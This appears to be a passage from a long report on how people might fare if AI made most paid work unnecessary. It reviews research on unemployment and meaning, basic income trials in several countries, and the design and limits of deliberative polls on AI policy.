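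People who retire from unemployment are the most revealing case. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed Germans as they reached retirement. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before, while long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied. Retirement changed the unemployed people's social category but gave them no job and no more routine, company or activity than before. As pensioners, they no longer broke the norm that working-age adults should earn their living.

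Retired people also have a dependable pension and no longer have to apply for jobs or answer to the benefits office, so part of the improvement may come from reversing the loss of control that Fryer describes. But other evidence supports the role of norms. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy if many others around them were also out of work. The shame of being unemployed could disappear in the abundance future, where nobody would be expected to have a job.

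Marienthal is a reason not to assume that unemployment is easier to bear when it is widespread. Most families there had lost their work, but being among others in the same position did little to console unemployed men. They were also poor and had grown up believing that they ought to earn a living, and a norm like that may last for years after people can no longer follow it.

### When nobody has a job

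Nearly all this evidence comes from people without jobs in societies where other people have them. That could make the abundance future look worse than it would be, because the unemployed now suffer from comparison with their neighbours. It could also make that future look better than it would be, because retired people, unlike a 25-year-old who has never been needed, can feel that they have done their share. Pensioners also live among institutions that working people keep going, and many look after grandchildren so that the parents can work.

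The experience of American housewives comes closer to a whole group losing necessary work. Stevenson describes how women whom law and custom kept out of most paid jobs built lives around their families, their neighbours and the skilled work of running a home. Then washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food made much of that skill unnecessary. At first this saved women no time, because standards rose. Housework still took the average mother 32 hours a week in 1965, which exceeds the combined total for both parents in 2011. Yet the work had lost much of its point, and in 1963 the writer Betty Friedan described the resulting unhappiness as "the problem that has no name".

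This history suggests that people can find a life meaningful without wages, but that they notice when their effort becomes unnecessary. Many of the women Friedan wrote about had comfortable incomes and families who loved them. Their unhappiness had causes other than the appliances, above all their lack of freedom. Paid work offered a way out, and over the following decades the share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60%. In the abundance future, where AI does nearly all the work, people who felt superfluous at home could not solve the problem by getting a job. The feminist writer Germaine Greer would have wanted a different solution anyway, since she thought women should not replace perfect housekeeping with another narrow measure of their worth.

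Stevenson also distinguishes life satisfaction from meaning, which arguments about abundance tend to conflate. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If that pattern holds, a large and widely shared rise in income should make people a good deal more satisfied. But in a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, though the difference disappears once researchers control for religion. In Japanese government surveys, *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, rises only weakly with income and is more closely tied to volunteering and community life. Anyone who judged the abundance future by life satisfaction alone might therefore call it a success and miss a widespread loss of purpose.

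Stevenson proposes giving more honour and support to roles outside the market, such as parent, neighbour, coach and volunteer. This is sensible, but people who lose a job do not automatically put more into these roles. Stevenson herself observes that men who lost steady work have often withdrawn from family and community life too. She also expects a difficult period in which AI makes old skills less valuable before people have found other sources of esteem.

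Researchers have only begun to study this interval. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people, some of whom did a writing or creative task with generative AI, which improved their work. When they moved on to a task without it, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. These were short tasks for strangers, so they hardly measure the meaning of a career. A widely reported 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, had seemed to offer better evidence. It claimed that 82% of scientists at a large company were less satisfied with their work after an AI tool arrived. In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data, so the figure can't be relied on.

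### Games as a replacement for work

No society has yet done without work, so philosophers have tried to imagine what people could sensibly do all day without it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits answered that they could play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could most easily carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that require a less efficient method because those rules make the game possible. In Suits's Utopia, machines supply every good on request and science has answered every question. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets bored and asks to build houses. He is allowed to, but his carpentry is now a game because anyone can have a house by wishing for one.

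Suits thought that games were what made life in Utopia worth living, and that this gave us a reason to value them now. But his book ends with a troubling vision in which the people of Utopia decide that a life of mere games is not worth living. They start to tell themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher is more cheerful about losing jobs. He argues that paid work is bad for most people, exposes them to domination by employers and is getting worse, in ways that individuals can't escape by choosing a better job. He worries, though, that automation could cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, such as which diseases are cured. People could try to keep that link by merging with machines and improving themselves, which he calls the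 cyborg utopia. He prefers a "virtual" utopia, where people pursue crafts, games and friendships with nothing of great practical importance at stake. This need not involve headsets or simulations, and Danaher points out that the skill, courage and affection involved would be as real as they are now.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme loss. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs to do paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, tidy the house and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, technology does those things better too. A pill keeps you fit, and a robot is a more patient parent than you are. This is a serious problem for Stevenson's remedy, because a capable enough machine might take several of the roles she recommends.

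Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive even then. People could set themselves goals that they must reach by their own efforts, or ask someone else to set such goals for them. Other purposes depend on who performs the act. A robot cannot keep a man's promise to his late wife that he would tend her grave. If Ruth's granddaughter wants a table her grandmother made, a better table from a machine would not be what she wants.

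Many people will feel that a difficulty they have chosen is no substitute for being needed. A climber and a mountain rescuer may cross the same ice with the same skill. If the climber turns back, nobody is worse off, and she can always decide that the summit doesn't matter. The rescuer has a reason to go on that doesn't depend on her mood, because someone else needs her. A society could give everyone mountains to climb and still have no one who needs rescuing. Leaving people stranded on purpose would not fix this, since it would only harm some people to make others feel useful.

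Games do create some needs. A string quartet cannot play without its cellist, and the other three will be let down if she stays at home. They could replace her with a machine, so they need her only because they want to play with people. That wish still makes the need real, and customers who buy Ruth's tables only because a law makes them don't have it.

Whether the abundance future could satisfy people like Ruth may then depend on how often people would still want one another when a machine would do. The refugees' concern for their standing at home suggests that, for many people, being needed by a few others may be enough. But some people have no one who needs them. According to figures Stevenson cites from American health authorities, a quarter of Americans say they have no one who gives them social or emotional support. A job now lets such people be useful to strangers who don't have to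 like them, so they would lose the most if people were needed only by those who wanted their company.

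## What basic income trials show

A basic income replaces the pay from a job but none of the job's other benefits, so basic income trials test part of the abundance future. Researchers usually pick people at random to receive regular, unconditional payments and compare them with similar people who receive little or nothing. Researchers can then learn whether recipients stop working, what they do with any time they gain, and how they feel.

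Public debate about these trials is mostly over whether people stop working. That matters if the government has to fund the income by taxing wages. In the abundance future, machines would make the tables whether or not Ruth went to her workshop, so how she spent her days and felt about them would matter more than how many hours she worked.

### Five trials

A trial without a comparison group can be very misleading. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020), a study of cash grants in Rwanda, reports that employment in the comparison group, which received no grant, rose from 33% to 48% in 18 months. Anyone who looked only at the recipients would have credited the cash with a gain that was happening anyway. This is a reason to be wary of *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 American pilots by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy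 group. The review concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 that were randomised and had published employment results, the share of people with a job rose by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

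One of the largest and most thorough American trials found a small fall in work instead. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the trial in Texas and Illinois. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 from households with low or modest incomes. From November 2020, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients of the larger payment worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

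Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more of it on childcare, exercise or improving themselves, and they did not find better jobs. They felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. These results give little support to the hope that people with more money will move into roles such as coach or neighbour, though 12 extra minutes a day leaves little time for such roles. The money did not make people think less of work. *New Research*, a page of abstracts by Sarah Miller, one of the trial's economists, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

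Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project") had much more positive results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone when they joined, and nearly all had a job. An index of mental health and wellbeing rose by 0.38 standard deviations during the payments and was still 0.36 higher 18 months after they ended. Recipients saved more than a third of the money, gave away 7% to 8% of it, and spent about 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

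They also reported more purpose in life than the comparison group, by 0.25 standard deviations. About half of this gap came from a decline in the comparison group, and the result is weaker if it isn't adjusted for how people felt at the start. Still, there is no sign that unearned money made their lives feel pointless. A companion paper, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), found no fall in employment and only a small shift to part-time work, which could be due to chance.

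The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Other villages received either the same daily amount for two years or a single lump sum, and 100 villages received nothing. The sample was 14,474 households, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that people in villages with a basic income worked as much as before overall, but moved from wage work to running their own small businesses. An earlier paper from the same trial, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020), reports modest reductions in hunger, sickness and depression.

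Finland's trial mainly tested incentives to work. In 2017 and 2018, Kela, the state social insurance agency, paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who could keep the money if they found a job. According to Kela's final results, they worked an average of 78 days over a 12-month period mostly in 2018, six more than other unemployed people. But the government tightened the rules on ordinary unemployment benefits in 2018, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the basic income caused. In a survey, recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, but fewer than a third of them responded.

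In 2022, Ireland began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists drawn by lot from more than 8,200 eligible applicants, according to *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025) by BIEN, an international network that promotes discussion of basic income. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) reports that after two years, recipients spent 11 hours a week more on their creative practice than the comparison group and were 15 points less likely to have felt downhearted or depressed. RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all* adds that they worked over three hours less outside the arts. Recipients had some reason to report long creative hours, since they were being paid to be artists, but they also completed more works.

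| Trial | Payment | People paid, and comparison group | Work | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000, against 2,000 who got $50 a month | 1.4 fewer hours a week; employment down 3.9 points | Higher in the first year only |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000, against about 173,000 other unemployed people | Six more days a year, partly for other reasons | Life satisfaction 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 |
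| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years | 107, against 1,580 | No clear change | Up 0.38 standard deviations, and lasting |
| Kenya, since 2018 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years, or for two; or a lump sum | Adults in 195 villages, against 100 villages | No overall change; more self-employment | Modest gains |
| Ireland, 2022–26 | €325 a week for just over three years | 2,000, against 997 | 11 more hours a week on art, over three fewer on other work | 15 points fewer felt downhearted or depressed |

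### Why the results differ

Chance does not explain the difference between the German and American results, even though the German trial paid so few people. Allowing for the margin of error, the German trial improved mental health by about 0.16 to 0.45 standard deviations, while the American researchers can rule out any lasting gain above 0.03.

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is how much money each person controlled. The average American household in the trial had three members, so $1,000 came to about $333 each, and parents could hardly keep it for themselves. A German living alone had the full €1,200, which raised household income by 46% to 110%, compared with about 40% in the American trial. Germans also have nearly universal health insurance, so an illness was less likely to use up the money.

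They add that some of the Americans stopped working and may have lost the benefits Jahoda described. This can't explain much, because employment fell by about four people in every hundred. To cancel an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations across all hundred, those four would each have had to become worse off by more than seven standard deviations, far more than leaving a job could plausibly cause.

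Recruitment also matters, because people who believe in basic income may use the money more purposefully or be keener to report that it helped. More than two million people signed up for the German trial after a public announcement, and about half of the final sample supported a universal basic income. The American organisers mostly sent letters offering "$50 or more" a month, so their recipients were probably less committed to the idea.

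The Irish trial probably overstates how many people would take up demanding projects of their own, because its recipients, unlike most people, already had a vocation and too little time for it. A similar programme in New York had smaller effects. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) reports that artists who received $1,000 a month there spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work, and earned less from both. In Ireland, recipients' income from art rose by more than €500 a month.

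Finland's payment replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, so recipients were hardly any richer unless they found work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) treats the trial as a test of removing "welfare traps", in which people who take a job lose much of what they earn because their benefits stop. The trial therefore shows little about what people do when they become richer. The Rwandan study suggests that the size of a payment can even reverse its effect on work, since moderate grants led people to work more and larger ones began to discourage it.

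Wellbeing gains faded in the United States but not in Germany, and in Ireland they seem to have grown. Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists* reports a six-point gap in feeling downhearted or depressed after the first year and a 15-point gap after the second. Even in Germany, people got used to part of the benefit. The gain in satisfaction with their income fell by about half over the three years, while the gains in sleep and general life satisfaction lasted.

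A success criterion has to settle how much weight to give wellbeing. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports a return of €1.39 for every euro of net cost. But almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits is the monetary value consultants assigned to improved wellbeing. Without it, the return would be about 28 cents per euro. A government could reasonably call the pilot a success if it cared about how artists' lives went, but would call it a failure if it cared only about output.

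### Paying a whole community

Most trials pay scattered individuals, whose neighbours still go to work. In the 1970s, the Canadian experiment Mincome offered a guaranteed income to everyone in Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, for about three years. Researchers call this a saturation site. Payments shrank as a family's earnings rose, but anyone whose income fell could rely on them.

The economist Evelyn Forget found in 2011 that hospital admissions in Dauphin fell by 8.5% relative to similar people elsewhere, and that more teenagers stayed in school for their final year. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) estimated that the share of people in the labour market fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed roughly 30% of that fall to living in a community where everybody could claim. If they are right, a trial that paid people scattered across different communities would have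 measured a fall of only about eight points. People may find it easier to leave a bad job when their friends can do the same, or feel less embarrassed about not working.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. It was $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found no fall in employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent the money locally, which created enough jobs to offset any that people left. In the abundance future, extra spending would create work for machines, so there would be no such offset.

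The dividend has survived for over four decades, but its size depends on politicians, whom Alaskans can vote out. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money set aside for it, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators must approve the payment annually.

### Workers displaced by AI

None of the five trials recruited people because AI had taken their work. The first scheme to do so, the AI Dividend, started in March 2026. It pays $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, and its organisers want AI companies to contribute. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* reports between 25 and 50 recipients. BIEN (2026) notes that the scheme does not meet its definition of a basic income, and reports initial funding of $300,000, enough for 25 people.

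A group of 25 recipients could reveal only a large effect. Even with a much bigger comparison group, the margin of error would be about 0.39 standard deviations, so a gain as large as Germany's could be indistinguishable from chance. The interviews may be more useful than the averages, since recipients could describe what money did and did not replace.

Larger plans are mostly still proposals, or offer something other than cash. Semafor describes a proposal for payments to Americans that would start automatically when economic indicators passed set thresholds, funded by a tax on AI use and public stakes in AI companies. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said that industries that "go away" would need some sort of basic income along with retraining, Fortune reported in February 2026. The largest sum so far is for training. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026)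 reports that RAISE US, a new American nonprofit, is starting with more than $500 million to help people adapt and find jobs. Retraining suits the jobs future, but it assumes that there will be jobs to retrain for.

### From a trial to the abundance future

Trials with an end date understate how many people would leave work if the income were permanent, because someone who knows the money will stop in three years would be unwise to give up their customers. The American recipients looked for jobs more actively in the final year. In Kenya, people promised payments for 12 years expanded their businesses more than people who received the same monthly amount for two years, so the promised length affects behaviour. But the Kenyan payment is far too small to live well on.

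Because trials end, they could overstate or understate how a permanent basic income would affect wellbeing. A permanent guarantee should be more reassuring than a temporary one, but people would also have longer to get used to it. The lasting gains in Germany may partly reflect savings. Recipients saved about €455 a month more than they otherwise would have, or some €16,000 over three years, and could still have had much of it 18 months later. The end of payments can also be uncomfortable, as in Ireland, where payments from the pilot stopped early in 2026, according to The Art Newspaper (2026), but money from the permanent scheme was not due until the second half of the year. That scheme has only 2,000 places and runs from 2026 to 2029, so although the programme is called permanent, it does not give any artist a permanent income.

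Because few people receive the money, recipients become richer than their friends as well as richer than before. Part of their satisfaction may come from this comparison and would disappear if everyone received the same amount, so trials may overstate how much satisfaction a basic income adds. They may also understate it for people without jobs, who would feel less ashamed if nobody around them worked. Results from Dauphin suggest that trials paying only a few people understate how much people would withdraw from work.

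Trials also rely on outside money. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that about 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, so no recipient paid higher taxes for it. In a national scheme funded by taxes, many people would pay in more than they received, and higher tax rates might discourage work. Trials therefore make a basic income look better than it would be in today's economy. King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists* notes that Finnish support for the idea fell significantly once pollsters mentioned the taxes it would need. In the abundance future, a basic income might not need taxes on wages, but it would depend on whoever owned or controlled the machines. A trial can't show whether they would keep paying, because its donors have already handed over the money.

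Basic income trials probably overstate how good people would feel if jobs disappeared, because no trial has given people money and also removed the possibility of being useful to an employer. In Germany, 94% of the sample worked for pay, so most recipients had a job and €1,200 a month on top of it. They could also look for more satisfying work, and their satisfaction with work did rise in the second half of the trial. A programme in Wales gave 18-year-olds leaving care a basic income for two years (Welsh Government, *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation*, 2026). They had hardly worked before, but they too were entering adulthood in a country where employers needed workers.

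Recipients also keep their bargaining power. *Welfare for the 21st century*, by the economists who evaluated the Marienthal job guarantee, explains how an unconditional income could increase it. Suppose a builder offers Ruth a contract on bad terms. With €1,200 a month she can refuse it, and the builder must improve the offer or do without a carpenter. Being able to refuse helps her even if she never does. In the abundance future the builder has a machine that can do the work, so he loses nothing if she refuses. German recipients felt more in control of their lives, by 0.32 standard deviations, but part of that may have depended on having an employer who needed their work. Trials are likely to overstate how much control the same money would give people whose labour nobody wanted.

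### What the trials mean for the four objections

The trials weaken only the crudest form of the second objection, that people would have nothing useful left to do. Many people in the Global Dialogues expected idleness to do harm, but recipients in these trials mostly kept working, saw friends, slept or made art, and they generally felt no worse. An organiser could fairly tell Ruth that a dependable income rarely leaves people unable to cope, but not that people do well when nobody needs them, because everyone in the trials was still needed by someone.

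The trials also weaken part of the fear that people would not run their own lives. Unconditional payments gave German recipients more choices, and no official told them how to spend the money. But no AI system was making decisions about their medical treatment or their laws, so the trials don't address that part of the fear.

The trials are good evidence that people value a guaranteed income while it lasts, but they don't show whether it would last. The worry that it wouldn't is largely about politics, and the history of Alaska's dividend gives people reason to ask for more than a politician's promise. Iran's government began monthly payments to almost the whole population in 2010, and high inflation then eroded most of their value without anyone having to abolish them.

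The trials have no bearing on the objection that people could no longer resist those in power. Every recipient lived in a society that still needed workers and taxpayers while a charity or a ministry paid them for a few years.

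## Running a deliberative poll

An interviewer can now tell Ruth how unemployed villagers, pensioners and people with a basic income have fared, but only she can say whether this changes her mind once she has had time to think and has heard from people who disagree with her. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to measure such considered preferences across a whole population. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia.

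A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think about a question if everyone had a good chance to consider it. Participants answer a questionnaire instead of writing recommendations as members of a citizens' assembly do.

### The procedure

1. **Random sample.** The organiser selects people by chance instead of inviting volunteers, so that campaigners and enthusiasts do not fill the room.
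2. **First questionnaire.** People answer before they see any material. Otherwise, nobody could tell which opinions they had brought with them.
3. **Balanced briefing.** Participants read the main facts and the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the text, and it should include people from opposing sides so that neither side alone chooses the facts.
4. **Moderated small groups.** About ten people discuss the proposals. A moderator manages the queue to speak, encourages quiet people and deals with abuse, so that the most confident person does not take over.
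5. **Questions to experts.** Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. This lets participants fill gaps in the briefing, and no single expert has the last word.
6. **Second questionnaire.** Participants answer the original questions again, individually. The group reaches no verdict, so nobody has to give in to the others.
7. **Control group.** Similar people answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate. If their answers change too, the cause may be the news, or the experience of answering the same questions twice.

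Step 1 is the hardest to carry out. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment for a forum on AI chatbots that Meta held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, which people choose to join. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 eventually did, or about 9% of those interviewed.

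Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weight the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But about 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found a few months later that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting by age or education doesn't correct for having too many participants who are interested in AI. In a poll on the abundance future, the people most afraid of AI might be the least likely to give up a weekend to discuss it. An organiser should put the main questions in the first questionnaire and compare the answers of people who attended with those of people who declined.

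### Why the control group matters

The Meta forum also had a control group of 1,108 people. Participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows how some average ratings changed.

| Proposal | Country | Participants | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
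| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not told | Germany | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

In the last row, German participants turned against undisclosed humanlike chatbots, but the control group, which had not deliberated, changed almost as much, and the remaining difference could be chance. Without the control group, comparing participants' answers before and after would have suggested that deliberation had changed their minds.

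Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation evidently changed some opinions. In the United States, though, only four of the 36 differences were significant, and if the proposals were independent, chance would produce at least that many about one time in ten.

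The comparison is also less reliable than a true experiment, because the people who turned up to deliberate may have differed from those who stayed away. In Germany, 40% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 81% of the controls completed the second questionnaire. The German participants and controls gave significantly different ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone deliberated.

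### What participants concluded about AI

At the Meta forum, support for using people's past conversations without telling them fell in all four countries, including from 44% to 34% in the United States. More than 70% in each country wanted companies to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% among Spanish participants, but people in every country objected if users would not know they were talking to a machine.

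Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India. It covered AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to fit their culture by asking users what they preferred rather than guessing from their location or language. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

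These findings bear on the fear that people would not run their own lives. Participants seem willing to let an AI system do a lot for them as long as they make the final decisions. A forum on AI glasses the same month had a similar result. Among its 319 American participants, support for letting the wearer control what the glasses record rose from 73% to 86%, and opposition to glasses that make decisions on their own rose from 55% to 73% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). But control over a personal device does not give people a say in how the economy works.

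Another Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab poll, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, was closer to public policy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated about proposals in a Colorado law on software that makes predictions and decisions about people. They discussed the software's use in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the duties of the companies that build and use it.

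### How large a change the poll can detect

The October 2025 poll had 273 national controls and 67 in Colorado. Suppose that about half of each group supports a proposal at the end. The margin of error for the gap between deliberators and controls is then

1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) = 0.091,

or about 9 percentage points. If 57% of deliberators and 50% of controls supported the proposal, the difference could easily be chance. For Colorado the margin is about 18 points, so even a gap between 65% and 50% would prove little.

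A real effect just above the margin is also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect would have to be about 13 points in the national poll and about 26 in Colorado. A margin of 5 points would require about 770 people in each group.

People who deliberate together do not give independent answers, because a persuasive member can sway a whole group. If answers within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.05, the 202 deliberators would give only as much precision as about 139 independent respondents, and the margin would rise to about 10 points.

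Comparing how each person's answer changed, instead of only the final answers, can reduce the margin. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.7, the national margin falls from 9 points to 7, ignoring the effect of the groups. If the correlation is below 0.5, comparing changes widens the margin, because the first answers add more noise than they remove. Ruth has probably never thought about the abundance future before, so her first answer may be close to a guess. For a question like this, the organiser should decide which comparison to use before seeing the results.

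Accurate percentages can also mislead if a headline gives only the rise in support. In the forum on AI glasses, support for glasses that ask permission before recording rose by 4.7 points, but opposition rose by 3.5. The share of people without an opinion fell by more than ten points, and the average rating hardly changed.

### Whether groups drift to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. Members hear more arguments for the popular side, and people who want approval move with the majority. In a 2005 experiment by Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss three political issues, including climate change. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

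Those groups were like-minded and had to try to reach a verdict, and a deliberative poll avoids both conditions. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues looked for the effect in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They found no strong or regular movement towards extremes, and if anything a faint movement towards the middle. Fishkin has a stake in the answer, but the evidence is extensive. At the Meta forum, too, the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together.

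The results of the forum on AI glasses are less reassuring. Of the twelve proposals whose average ratings changed significantly, ten moved away from the middle of the scale, in the direction the participants already leaned. This might be Sunstein's effect, or most participants might have had a sensible first reaction and then heard good reasons for it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares participants with controls only before the event, so its results can't show how much of the change came from deliberation.

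Random assignment can still leave some groups with a large majority on one side. Among people who picked a side in the Global Dialogues, about 57% preferred the jobs society to the income society. If an organiser put such people into groups of ten at random, about one group in seven would have at least eight members on the same side. The organiser could use the first questionnaire to mix the groups more evenly, and could check whether opinions shifted more in groups that started with a larger majority.

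### Whether the briefing steers the result

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures for ten national samples from Meta's three forums on AI since 2023. In all ten, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose after deliberation, by as little as 1 point in South Africa and as much as 12 in Turkey. Ten rises out of ten are unlikely to be chance, and a critic could reasonably suspect that a forum held by a technology company makes participants view technology more favorably.

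Knowledge might explain the pattern instead. Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, with a control group, on governments' use of AI to place refugees, help unemployed people into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall once they knew more about the cases, according to the summary in *Science and Technology* from the Stanford Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

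This doesn't rule out bias from the briefing, since much of the knowledge came from it. Participants in the glasses forum also learned more vocabulary than substance. The share who could identify a description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. More than half consulted a chatbot that could answer only from the briefing materials, so it could not fill gaps in the briefing. 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

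Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found in 2003 that members of a small Australian citizens' jury changed their minds mainly while taking in information, and less during the formal discussion. If that is typical, the people who write the briefing have more influence than the moderators.

Organisers usually have reviewers vet the briefing for bias. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Indian academics. Reviewers can catch a false or loaded sentence, but they may all share an assumption that participants would question. A more direct test for bias is to write two briefings, each led by a different side, and assign them to participants at random. With 200 people reading each, the organiser would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points caused by the briefings. If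 both groups reached similar conclusions, critics would have much less reason to say that the briefing steered participants.

### Whether the changes last

The best evidence on whether the effects of deliberation last comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed five issues, including immigration and healthcare, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and a control group again about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that participants still differed from the controls in how they intended to vote and how they voted, and attributes this to greater political engagement.

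This shows that a weekend of deliberation can affect people for a year, but people can stay more engaged in politics and still return to their old views on a particular policy. So anyone polling people about the AI transition should send both groups a third questionnaire after a year. If 30% of each group dropped out, the margin of error in a poll the size of the national one would rise from 9 points to about 11.

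Fading would not necessarily discredit the result, since an argument that persuaded Ruth is no worse if she later forgets it. A bigger problem is that circumstances change. Before deliberating, 50% of the Americans at Meta's 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 38% at the 2025 forum. That 12-point fall is larger than the rise that deliberation produced in either year. The subject can change too. Colorado's deliberators discussed a law that changed within the year. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the state has since dropped the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", relying on its existing discrimination laws instead, and no longer requires lengthy impact assessments.

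### Who picks the question

Participants in a deliberative poll can question experts but cannot rewrite the questionnaire. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) says that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Publication lets outsiders check the answers without giving them a say in the questions.

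Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) lists a guiding question about how expectations of privacy will change "as Wearables become more ubiquitous". This takes for granted that the devices will spread. The proposals about the glasses covered what they should record and who should set the rules. A participant who thought nobody should sell the glasses could vote against each kind of use, but none of the proposals stated that view.

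These polls can help a company decide how its chatbot should behave. But they asked how products and rules should work, so they don't show what kind of future people want. The forum on AI glasses came closest to asking about that, because it had people imagine the world in ten years, when such glasses were common. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose what to record was 71% in that scenario and 73% in the present. The preference may be stable, or adding "in ten years" to a question may not be enough to make people imagine a different world.

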